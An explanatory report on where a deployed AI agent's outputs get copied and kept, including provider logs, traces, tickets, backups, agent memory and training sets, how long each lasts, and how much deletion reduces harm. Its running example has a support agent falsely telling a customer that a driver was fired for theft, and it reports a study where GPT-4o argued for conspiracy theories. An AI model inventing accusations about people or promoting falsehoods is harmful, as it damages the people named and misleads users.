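# Where the Text of Deployed AI Agents Is Kept, and What Deletion Can Do About It

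## How one agent reply becomes many stored copies

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email or code. Businesses deploy agents to answer customers, write software and deal with paperwork. Most of them rent the model from the company that runs it, called the provider. The business that builds or deploys the agent is called the operator. An agent's output is everything it writes during a task, including replies to customers, posts, code, instructions to its tools and the reasoning it writes out before acting.

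Much of this text remains after the task ends. Any place that holds a copy of an output is a store, and ordinary business software creates stores at nearly every step, mostly for sensible reasons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep complete records of inputs and outputs by default, because investigators without them may be unable to work out why an agent caused harm. The paper also acknowledges that such records can contain personal information. An error about a person may therefore remain in stores that the person does not know about.

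### One false reply, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop runs a support agent on a provider's model. A customer, Priya Nair, asks why her sofa has not arrived. The agent looks up the order and finds a note that the driver, Tom Hale, came off the route that morning. Hale was at the dentist, but the agent tells Nair that the shop removed him for stealing from customers. The shop and both people are invented, but the systems the reply passes through are ordinary commercial ones.

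The first copy exists before Nair has finished reading the reply. OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for businesses that use its models through its programming interface, describes two kinds of storage. Abuse-monitoring logs help OpenAI enforce its usage policies, and they may contain prompts, responses and the labels that automatic classifiers attach to them. Application state is text that a feature keeps to work, such as a saved conversation. The retention period, which is how long a record is kept before deletion, is normally about a month for the logs, while a saved conversation stays until the operator deletes it. If Nair writes back, the agent's software will usually send the earlier turns to the model with the new message, so the sentence about Hale reaches the provider a second time, now as input.

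Some operators have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists images that may show child sexual abuse as an exception. For the shop, this arrangement could eliminate the provider's copy but not the others, since text sent to outside services falls under those services' own retention policies.

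The operator also keeps its own record. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or run, including inputs and outputs. A trace is a step-by-step technical record that developers use for debugging and monitoring, and an operator's whole collection of traces and events is its observability log. Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation of an open standard for monitoring software, defines a trace more loosely as the path of a request through an application, which need not include any of the conversation. An agent's trace generally does include the conversation. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes it as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. The shop's trace would then show the note about the route and perhaps the written guess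 that treated an absence as a theft, neither of which Nair ever saw.

A trace may also be stored by a company that neither Nair nor Hale would think of. According to *Data Privacy*, from the monitoring firm Sentry, the firm's agent integrations collect prompts, model responses and tool call results unless the developer turns this off. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* says that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents sends traces to OpenAI's systems by default. An operator could therefore be keeping traces without having chosen to.

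The next copy is in the support ticket, the record a business uses to track a customer's request. Zendesk (2026) announced that, from 4 May 2026, its widely used ticket software would create a ticket for every conversation a bot handles, even if no employee takes part. The ticket also appears in Nair's interaction history, where staff will find it the next time she gets in touch. According to Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations*, nobody can delete the ticket while the conversation is open, and deleting it later leaves the underlying data in the company's messaging system. The standard programming commands for listing tickets also leave these tickets out unless the request asks for them specifically, so a script written before the change could miss tickets that contain Hale's name.

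Nair then asks for a human, so the conversation becomes a regular ticket and the ordinary email rules apply. An employee replies, apologising for the sentence about Hale and quoting it. A standard rule of the kind Zendesk supplies emails the reply to Nair and everyone copied on the ticket, in this case her brother. The accusation is now in two mailboxes that the shop doesn't control.

The employee also opens a thread in Slack, a workplace chat service, from within the ticket to ask colleagues what happened. Zendesk records the thread in both the ticket and Slack. If an administrator deletes the Slack channel, staff can still open the discussion in the ticket, but deleting the thread from the ticket removes it from both places. On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for the life of the workspace unless an owner chooses otherwise, and some settings keep deleted messages available in exports.

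A backup is a spare copy of a system's data that lets its owner recover from a failure or mistake. The shop and its suppliers make backups on a schedule, regardless of what they contain. Deletion can also prompt a backup. *Deletion schedules*, a page in the software company GitLab's staff handbook, advises administrators to consider backing up critical data before they turn on automatic deletion of tickets.

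The agent may also save to its memory, which is stored text it can read again in later sessions. Suppose the shop's agent saves a short note at the end of each conversation, and the note for this one reads, "Late delivery, driver removed for theft, customer upset." Such notes are commonly stored in a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. OpenAI keeps the contents of its vector stores until the operator deletes them.

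Finally, Nair posts a screenshot of the exchange on a social network, with the sentence typed out in the caption. Other people save and repost it. Months later, a program that gathers web pages copies the caption into a training set, the text developers use to build a new model. The sentence can reach a training set this way even though OpenAI does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in. Ezell and colleagues list personal information in training data among the factors that can contribute to later incidents.

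### Who holds, reads and deletes each copy

The table lists the nine copies in this example. Its entries describe typical arrangements, and a contract or a changed setting can alter most of them.

| Copy | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | The provider | Weeks by default; longer where law or safety requires | The provider's authorised staff; automatic classifiers | The provider; the operator can delete saved conversations |
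| Operator's trace | The shop, a monitoring company or the provider | As long as the shop's plan and settings allow | The shop's developers; sometimes the monitoring company's staff | The shop, through whichever service holds it |
| Support ticket | The ticket company, on the shop's behalf | Until staff or a deletion schedule remove it | Support staff; AI features in the ticket software | Administrators and staff with permission |
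| Notification email | The email service of each recipient | Until each recipient deletes it | Each recipient and anyone they forward it to | Each recipient, in one mailbox only |
| Staff chat | The chat company, with a second copy in the ticket | Often the life of the workspace | Channel members; people who can run exports | The message's author; workspace owners, through retention settings |
| Backup | The shop and its suppliers | Until the next scheduled overwrite | A few technical staff, usually after restoring it | The holder, often only by replacing the whole backup |
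| Agent memory | The shop or the provider | Until the shop deletes it | The agent, in any later session that retrieves it; developers | The shop |
| Screenshot | Nair, the social network and whoever saved it | No fixed limit | Anyone | Nair or the network for the post; each holder for a saved copy |
| Training set | Whoever gathered the page, and anyone they passed it to | No fixed limit | Developers; the public, if the set is open | Each holder, for its own copy; a model already trained on it is a separate problem |

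Tom Hale, the one person the sentence harms, does not appear in the last column. He cannot delete any of the copies himself and can ask others to delete them only if he learns that they exist. No single holder has a complete list of the copies. The shop comes closest, but it cannot access Nair's brother's mailbox and may not know about the screenshot.

Deletion can also be either soft or permanent. Soft deletion hides a record from users but leaves it recoverable. Zendesk explains that a deleted ticket first moves to a separate view, where administrators can restore it. If the ticket is then permanently deleted, Zendesk scrubs what users wrote but keeps a record that the ticket existed. According to Zendesk, editing a ticket restarts the waiting period for scheduled deletion, so if staff black out Hale's name but leave the rest, a ticket on a one-year schedule lasts a year from that edit.

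A legal hold is a duty to keep records for a legal case, and it overrides the ordinary schedule and stops deletion altogether. If Hale sues for defamation, the shop may have to preserve the ticket he wanted deleted. By then he may well want it kept, since it is his best proof of what the agent told Nair. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), exempts data that someone needs to bring or defend a legal claim.

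### Copies that sit unread and copies that are read again

Some of the nine copies could do Hale much more harm than others. A backup that nobody opens before the next one overwrites it has probably done him no damage, while a single note in the agent's memory could lead the agent to repeat the accusation to every customer on his route.

Regulators have made a similar distinction for years. In 2012 the ICO acknowledged that inert data is less likely to harm a person, as Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) reported. The ICO was prepared to tolerate data that an organisation had put "beyond use" without deleting it. According to Out-Law News, the organisation must not use the data in any way that affects the person, must give no other organisation access, must keep the data secure and must commit to deleting it permanently once that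 becomes possible. The ICO still applies this idea to backups, adding that the risk depends on context. Putting it into practice seems harder. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists problems with deleting data in backups among seven main challenges, according to MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026).

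An old support ticket used to go unread until an employee had a reason to open it, but since 2012 software has begun to read such records too. Zendesk promotes its May 2026 change partly by saying that its AI features can work across all conversations, which gives an assistant that drafts suggestions for staff access to what the bot wrote earlier. OpenAI shows developers how to turn each trace into a compact document and look for patterns across thousands of them. Anthropic advises teams to convert user-reported failures into test cases, which is good engineering but would also copy the sentence about Hale into a test suite, including the name unless someone changed it.

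These are derived copies, meaning summaries, indexes, memory entries and trained models made from another record. They deserve more suspicion than plain duplicates because they can turn a true record into a false one. The ticket accurately records that the agent told Nair that Hale was a thief. The memory note, "driver removed for theft", is false because summarising dropped the speaker and kept the accusation. An employee who opens the ticket sees Nair's disbelief and the shop's apology a few lines further down, but a later agent that retrieves only the note sees neither. Deleting the note would not harm Hale, whereas deleting the ticket could deprive him of his evidence.

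Summarizing a ticket also creates derived copies. Zendesk offers developers a model instruction for a script that collects a ticket's public comments and sends them to an OpenAI model for summary. Running the script on Nair's ticket would produce a summary and, by default, a new entry in a provider's log. The retention period for that entry would start on the day of the summary, even though the original log entry might have expired months before.

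A copy that starts out unread may be read later, such as when an engineer restores a backup after a crash, a court orders a company to produce its logs, or a company switches on a new feature that searches old tickets. It is therefore useful to ask, for any store, how likely a person or a machine is to read the copy later and what they would do with it.

### Kinds of evidence

Companies' own documents state what they promise to keep and delete, which may differ from what their machines hold. Measurements of logs and disks can reveal that difference, but only for the systems that someone examined. When researchers or journalists find stored conversations open to strangers, this proves that exposure happens but gives little indication of how often. Experiments can test, under artificial conditions, whether a later agent repeats a false record it has read. Case reports trace what happened to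 real outputs, but are biased towards the ones that caused trouble. Court records can establish what a company actually preserved. Laws and regulators' guidance establish what it must do, whether or not it complies.

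## A simple model of how storage changes the harm of one output

The harm a stored copy does depends on how often someone comes across it, what happens each time, and how long it lasts. Risk analysts already combine these quantities. One method companies use to estimate their own security losses multiplies the number of loss events in a year by the size of each loss. *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis* (Cronk and Shapiro, 2021) adapts this method to estimate losses to the people whose data a company handles. The Open University's *Privacy Risk Assessment* compares such methods and lists the retention period among the factors that determine frequency in one of them.

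For a single output, the same idea gives this formula:

H = h₀ + Σᵢ ∫ λᵢ(t) · hᵢ(t) dt, with each integral running from t = 0 to t = Tᵢ

- H is the expected harm, meaning the average over everything that might happen to the output.
- h₀ is the harm at the first reading, such as Priya Nair believing that Tom Hale is a thief.
- i labels a store, and Σᵢ adds up all the stores.
- t is the time in years since the store received its copy.
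- λᵢ(t) is the rate, in occasions per year, at which someone reads, leaks or reuses that copy.
- hᵢ(t) is the harm on one such occasion.
- Tᵢ is the store's retention period.

The integral adds up the harm over time. If the rate λ and the harm per occasion h stay constant, the store contributes λ × h × T.

Cronk and Shapiro break frequency down into how many opportunities people have to misuse data, how often they would take one, whether they have the skill, and what obstacles they face. By that breakdown, a provider's log should have a low rate of misuse, because few people have access to it and an outsider would have to break in, whereas a public archive is open to anyone.

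### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. One unit is the harm at the first reading, and every later exposure also does one unit of harm.

| Store | Retention period | Exposures per year (invented) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider log | 30 days | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Support ticket | 3 years | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Public archive | 10 years | 2 | 20 |

The total, including the first reading, is about 21.15 units. Deleting the provider log immediately would lower it by 0.0016 units, or about 0.008%. Deleting the ticket would lower it by 0.7%, and keeping the sentence out of the archive would lower it by 95%.

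Cronk and Shapiro warn that many privacy scores are arbitrary numbers with no intrinsic meaning, and the numbers in this model would be too if read as estimates. But changing them shows how much the result depends on them. The log's exposure rate would have to be about 130 times as high for the log to make up 1% of the total. Without the archive, the log would still make up only 0.14% of what remained.

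Copies made from the log can add far more harm than the log itself. Suppose that on day 20 an engineer pastes the log entry into a public bug report, and a second archive saves the page on the same terms as the first. The new copy adds 20 units of harm, about 12,000 times the log's own contribution, and deleting the log on day 30 does not remove it. Even a 1% chance of such a copy would add 0.2 units of expected harm, compared with the log's own 0.0016. A shorter retention period reduces this risk because it leaves fewer days in which someone can make the copy. If the 1% chance is spread evenly over the 30 days, keeping the log for only ten days cuts the 0.2 units to about 0.07.

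### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula treats stores as separate, but text is often copied from one to another. Suppose each copy leads, over its lifetime, to an average of m further copies. Counting the original, the total is 1 + m + m² + … copies, which comes to 1/(1 − m) when m is below one. That is two copies if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m reaches one, the sum has no limit, and deleting every copy on schedule may never get rid of the text. AI systems that search their own past output can raise m. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes how retrieval can bring generated text back as material for later outputs once it enters a collection. The paper also suggests that the details of an error may survive after the error is no longer presented as true in later texts.

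Some stores have no retention period, so a copy stays until someone removes it. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examined the files of standing instructions that developers keep for coding agents. The longer an instruction had been there, the less likely anyone was to delete it, and the paper's fitted curve implies that 74.5% of instructions are never deleted. Imperfect recall was the best-fitting explanation, which suggests that developers keep lines whose purpose they have forgotten. Instruction files are unusual stores, so the percentage may not apply to tickets or mailboxes. Open-ended retention is also less worrying when hardly anyone reads the store. At the invented rate of 0.05 exposures a year, the ticket would take 400 years to reach the number of exposures the archive reaches in ten.

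Records also tend to leak in bulk. In a log of one million records, each with a 2% chance of exposure in a year, about 20,000 would leak every year if records leaked independently. If they could only leak together, all one million would leak about once in fifty years, and none would leak in other years. Hale's expected harm is the same in both cases unless the size of the leak changes the harm per record. A larger leak could reduce that harm, because thieves with a million records may never get to his, or increase it, because they may find several records about him and combine them.

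Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, compared US breach reports with crime surveys from 2008 to 2021 and found that identity theft rose a month or two after very large breaches. Their lowest estimate of the cost to victims was 16 times the settlement for the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, but did not exceed the settlement for the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. They take the narrowing gap as evidence that each stolen record does less damage as stolen data piles up. They may be right, but their case studies cover only three breaches, and a larger settlement would also narrow the gap.

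The formula includes only harm, but a stored record can also help someone detect a mistake or limit the damage. After a contractor exposed passwords belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, detailed logs let the agency show that nobody had used the passwords outside its own systems, according to its account in Krebs on Security (2026). A complete model would subtract such benefits. In the example, a 1% chance that the provider log prevents one later exposure is worth 0.01 units, about six times the expected harm of keeping the log.

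### How different harms change with time

So far in the model, every exposure has done the same harm, however old the copy is. Real harms vary in how they change with the copy's age, and this determines how much a late deletion can achieve. The next table compares keeping a copy with deleting it after one year, in a store that someone reads twice a year for ten years. The assumptions are again invented.

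| Harm | Assumption | Harm if kept | Harm if deleted after a year | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | The owner revokes it after two weeks | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Outdated fact | The fact changes every two years on average | 16.0 | 0.43 | 97% |
| Defamation, steady interest | Readings continue at the same rate | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| Defamation, fading interest | The reading rate halves every six months | 1.44 | 1.08 | 25% |
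| Dangerous instructions | The same instructions are easy to find elsewhere after three years | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Error in a person's file | Harm per reading grows by half a unit a year | 70 | 2.5 | 96% |

A credential is a password or key that lets software into a service, and an agent might print one into a log while fixing a bug. It is dangerous for as long as it works. Revoking it makes every copy useless, including copies that nobody can delete because nobody knows they exist. Owners are often slow to revoke credentials. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, scanned about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys, which had been public for an average of 12 months. After the team emailed the owners, about half of the keys disappeared from the sites within two weeks. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets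 Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) that 64% of the keys it had found working in 2022 still worked four years later.

Facts that go out of date behave in the opposite way, because the copy starts out correct. *Managing Periodically Updated Data in Relational Databases*, a paper from 2000, treats deletions in a source database as random events, so the share of copied records still in the source falls exponentially. The same reasoning applies to an address or a job title. If such a fact changes every two years on average, a stored copy has a 39% chance of being wrong after one year and 78% after three. Deleting the copy after a year therefore prevents nearly all the harm.

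A defamatory sentence is false from the start, and each new reader may think worse of its subject. How much harm deletion prevents depends on when people read the sentence. If most read it in the first few months, a person who learns of it a year later can prevent only a small part of the harm by having it deleted. An old accusation that turns up whenever an employer searches for the person's name is closer to the steady case, in which new readers keep arriving at a constant rate.

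The harm from dangerous instructions, such as those for making a weapon, is harder to quantify. Nearly all readers will do nothing with them, but one might kill people, so the average harm depends on a rare event whose probability nobody knows well. A stored copy adds to the danger only while the same instructions are hard to find elsewhere. Instructions for breaking into a computer system also stop working once the owner fixes the flaw.

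An error in a person's file may become more harmful with age. A clinic, employer or insurer usually opens the file when it has a decision to make about that person, so the file is read rarely, but each reading matters. Over the years, the staff who might have spotted the error leave, and their successors add entries that rely on it.

### When the reader also sees a correction

Some readers of a stored falsehood will also see that it was wrong, as staff who open Nair's ticket see the shop's apology. But psychologists have found that a falsehood can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn it is false, which is called the continued influence effect.

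*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable materials, and a later one corrects it. When participants then answer questions about what happened, some still rely on the careless storage even though they remember the correction. One explanation is that readers build a mental picture of the event and keep the false cause because removing it leaves a gap. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) report evidence for this explanation from a study of 435 people. If it is right, "Hale was at the dentist" should work better than "Hale did not steal" because it explains why he left the route, but it would also store one more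 personal fact about him.

The influence that remains after a correction seems to be small on average. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, correction did not entirely remove the falsehood's influence. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, which was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked less well when people had met the falsehood several times beforehand, when it came from a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction. Storage makes repeated exposure and delay more likely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which is a reason for the shop to apologise in its own name.

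Researchers disagree about how to measure whether corrections of false scientific claims work. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that it had pooled two different effects: how much a correction changes beliefs, measured against people who saw only the falsehood, and how much of the falsehood's influence remains after a correction, measured against people who never saw it. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two and found that corrections shifted beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and that an influence of 0.39 remained, but he warns against citing either average because the studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*,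 defend the pooling but agree that corrections have some effect, which they put at 0.39. They also found signs that researchers leave weak results unpublished in both groups of studies, so both effects may be smaller than they appear.

The experiments closest to Hale's case are the three in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), each with about 300 people. Participants read 27 statements about the behaviour of a fictional man named John, one of which was seriously damaging, and then rated how likeable he was. Some saw a retraction of the damaging statement before rating him. In two experiments, on an affair and on a neighbour's tree, the retraction removed any detectable effect. In the third, where the statement accused John of kicking his dog in the head, about a fifth of the damage remained. The pooled result was inconclusive, and the team suggests that the true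 effect may be very small. In an earlier study of medical files by some of the same researchers, however, a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected people's judgments after a clear retraction.

In the formula, a correction that removes four fifths of the harm would cut the archive's 20 units to 4 only if every reader sees the correction. A caption that quotes the accusation without the apology still causes the full harm.

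This evidence doesn't establish how people respond to a corrected sentence from an AI agent, because the classic experiments use statements written by researchers, and John's judges typically finished in about eight minutes. Direct tests with AI text give some grounds for optimism, though few people who read an old ticket will get as thorough a correction as the participants did. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, which raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted its own false claims, then lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below where it had started.

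Other results are less encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant that had just made four errors in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of an official confessing to bribery. In the first experiment, 53% of those warned that the video was fake still judged him guilty because of it, compared with 12% of those who saw a version with the confession obscured. A video is more vivid than a line in a ticket, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge.

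The largest gap in this evidence is how long corrections last. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, but a ticket or an archive can hold a falsehood for years. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections shown without the original claim, and after one week they no longer reduced reliance on the falsehood.

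## What model providers say they keep

The worked example gave the provider's log a retention period of 30 days. That figure comes from providers' help pages, developer guides and privacy policies. Most providers use it somewhere, but they don't all count from the same moment. The 30 days usually start when the provider receives or generates the text if a business is using the provider's programming interface, or API, but on a consumer chatbot they usually start when the user deletes the chat, which the user may never do.

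### Logs and saved conversations

OpenAI usually keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state has separate rules, which vary by feature. If the furniture shop's agent uses the Chat Completions interface, where the operator sends the whole conversation each time, OpenAI normally keeps little beyond the log. If the agent uses the Responses interface, OpenAI also stores the reply for at least 30 days unless the shop turns storage off.

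One copy is therefore kept for at most thirty days, and another for at least thirty. A developer who had read only about the logs could easily misjudge how long the sentence about Tom Hale would last.

Anthropic's terms have a similar split. According to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, unless a contract, the law or its usage policy requires otherwise. But Anthropic also sells Claude Managed Agents, a service in which it hosts the agent for the operator. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts from this service are not deleted automatically and stay until the operator deletes them.

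Google offers developers logs for their own use, separate from any it keeps to monitor abuse. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these logs cover the exchange from request to response and are kept for up to 55 days by default. Logging is on by default for one of Google's interfaces, and for another in projects created since 26 October 2026. An operator can turn logging off or shorten the period to as little as seven days. The operator can also copy logs into a dataset, which has no set retention period. If the shop built a test set from its agent's mistakes this way, the sentence about Hale could remain there for years after the original log expired.

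Automatic deletion can also be slow. Google Cloud's service for agents that answer questions about a company's data deletes a conversation after 180 days without activity. Customers can then neither see nor recover the text, but a 30-day soft-deletion period begins, and Google Cloud can take up to 63 days from the start of that period to finish erasing it. An abandoned conversation could therefore last 243 days. If the operator has turned on conversation logging, a second copy of each question and answer stays in the operator's own database until the operator deletes it.

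### How zero data retention works

Operators must apply to OpenAI for zero data retention and be approved. OpenAI then leaves their prompts and responses out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any request from their software to save a response. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps this content out of the logs but still lets features save application state.

Some features store text even when the operator has zero data retention. At OpenAI these include saved conversations, uploaded files and vector stores. At Anthropic they include managed agents, uploaded files, code execution (up to 30 days) and batch processing (29 days), in which the operator submits many requests at once and collects the results later. Agents tend to need such features because an agent that works for hours has to keep its files and earlier steps somewhere. Anthropic's memory tool qualifies for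 zero data retention, but only because the operator, rather than Anthropic, stores the memories.

Providers also make exceptions for safety. If Anthropic flags a conversation for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years, even under zero data retention. It also keeps the results of the automatic safety classifiers that do the flagging. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after telling the customer. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its most capable models come with at least 30 days of retention by default, a requirement that was disputed in 2026.

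Using a search engine can create another record. An agent on Google's business platform can look up facts with Google Search before it answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that Google stores the queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer, and that customers who use the feature cannot turn off this storage.

Zero data retention would probably still work for the shop. A false remark about a delivery driver is unlikely to trigger a classifier for cyberattacks or weapons, so the provider would have no reason to keep it. But the benefit to Hale would be small, because the log caused so little of the harm in the worked example.

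### Consumer chats

People who use a chatbot directly usually want to return to old conversations, so providers save them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that chats stay in an account until the user deletes them. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It may keep the chat longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Files that the user saved separately remain after the chat is deleted.

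Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for removing a deleted chat from the company's back-end systems. If the user allows Anthropic to train models on their chats, the company may also keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score is a classifier's estimate of whether the text breaks a rule. Anthropic could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the text needed to check it.

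Google deletes chats with its Gemini assistant after 18 months by default, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users can change this to three months, 36 months or no limit. The saved data can include the model's reasoning steps and the actions it took, so an agent's saved data resembles a trace. Human reviewers read some chats to judge whether the replies were inaccurate or harmful. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

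Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the person who wrote the chat more than anyone it mentions. If Priya Nair had asked Gemini about her delivery, the unlinked transcript could still contain Hale's full name. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and addresses from conversations with Copilot, its consumer assistant, before training on them. That would protect Hale as long as the filter detected his name.

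Sending feedback on a reply can cause the provider to keep the chat longer. When a user turns off Gemini's Keep Activity setting, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours. If the user then sends feedback on a reply, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. A user who clicks "thumbs down" on a false claim about Hale alerts the company to an error it may need to fix, but the claim may then stay on file for years.

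### Retention periods compared

The table gives the main terms for each type of product. "Flagged" means an automatic system has marked the text as a possible breach of the provider's rules. The terms for Google's business platform come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The terms for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, come from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's public answer to a customer.

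| Provider and product | Type | Usual period | What may last longer | Page as it stood on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | De-identified chats; separately saved files; legal and security needs | 18 November 2026 |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT workspaces | Business | Until a user or the workspace's policy deletes it, then up to 30 days | Legal and security needs | 18 November 2026 |
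| OpenAI: API | API | Up to 30 days in logs | Application state, in some features until deleted | 6 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Training data and feedback, five years; flagged chats, two; scores, seven | 10 July 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work | Business | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Feedback, five years; flagged chats, two; scores, seven | 8 June 2026 |
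| Anthropic: API | API | Up to 30 days | Managed agents' transcripts, until deleted; flagged text, two years | 7 June 2026 |
| Google: Gemini Apps | Consumer | 18 months | Chats read by reviewers, three years | 4 August 2026 |
| Google Cloud: Agent Platform | Business | Abuse logs only for flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Some advanced models have all prompts and replies logged, for up to 30 days | 23 November 2026 |
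| Google: Gemini API developer logs | API | Up to 55 days | Datasets, no set limit | 1 November 2026 |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Consumer | 18 months | Data already used in training | 15 August 2026 |
| Singh: OpenAI models on Azure | API | Up to 30 days | Nothing listed; approved customers can avoid storage | 24 February 2025 |

### Why customers get different terms

Some of the differences come from how people use the products. Consumers expect to find last month's chats, while an operator's software usually keeps its own record and may not need the provider to keep anything after the reply arrives. Legal roles matter too. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, meaning it handles the data on the operator's behalf, so the operator has more say over what happens to it.

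Providers also want consumer chats for training. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, citing model development and safety improvements. The change did not apply to business products or the API. Businesses often have confidential material to protect and enough money at stake to negotiate. Google Cloud exempts customers who have signed a master agreement from its ordinary logging of flagged prompts, but not customers on the standard online terms.

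Developers who join Google's Contributor Tier pay up to 50% less for some models, and in return Google may use their data to improve its products, including by training models. The discount might appeal to a furniture shop with thin margins. Google tells developers not to send personal information under this scheme, but a support agent can hardly avoid handling names and addresses.

The terms for using a model can also depend on who sells access to it. Singh explains that text sent to OpenAI's models through Azure stays within Microsoft's systems, where OpenAI cannot access it. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies. In the strictest mode that AWS's *Data retention* describes, Amazon does not keep requests and responses in durable storage or share them with the company that made the model.

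The provider may therefore keep its copy of the accusation against Hale for 30 days or for several years, depending on which product the shop bought and which features its developers chose.

### Deleted chats and training runs

Suppose a user allows training in January, the provider starts training a model in March, and the user deletes a chat in April. By May the provider has deleted the chat from its back-end storage, but the model it releases in July may still have been trained on it.

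Anthropic acknowledges that deleting a chat keeps it out of the training of future models but does not remove it from training runs already under way or from models that have finished training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings so that it predicts the training text better, and deleting the text from a database afterwards does not reverse those adjustments. To remove the chat's influence with certainty, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without it, at great expense.

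Turning off training has similar limits. At Anthropic, opting out covers both old and new chats, but only for future training. Microsoft applies an opt-out only to future conversations, and it may still use conversations for other product improvements, advertising and security.

Even so, the finished model may not be able to repeat the deleted chat, because a single conversation is a tiny part of the training data and models reproduce only some of what they are trained on. But deleting the chat doesn't determine whether the model can repeat it.

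### The Stanford study of privacy policies

Companies spread these terms across many pages, which makes them hard to compare. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team chose these companies because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

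The team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the notices that users see. They read the resulting 28 documents and labelled them by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. A second team member checked each person's labels. They did not use language models for this work because they did not trust them to be accurate enough.

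King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot that it may keep interactions and use them to develop AI models. For Anthropic, they took account of its switch from opt-in to opt-out training, announced in August 2025. The team described a "two-tiered" system in which business customers were typically excluded from training by default, while consumers had to opt out and did not always have that option.

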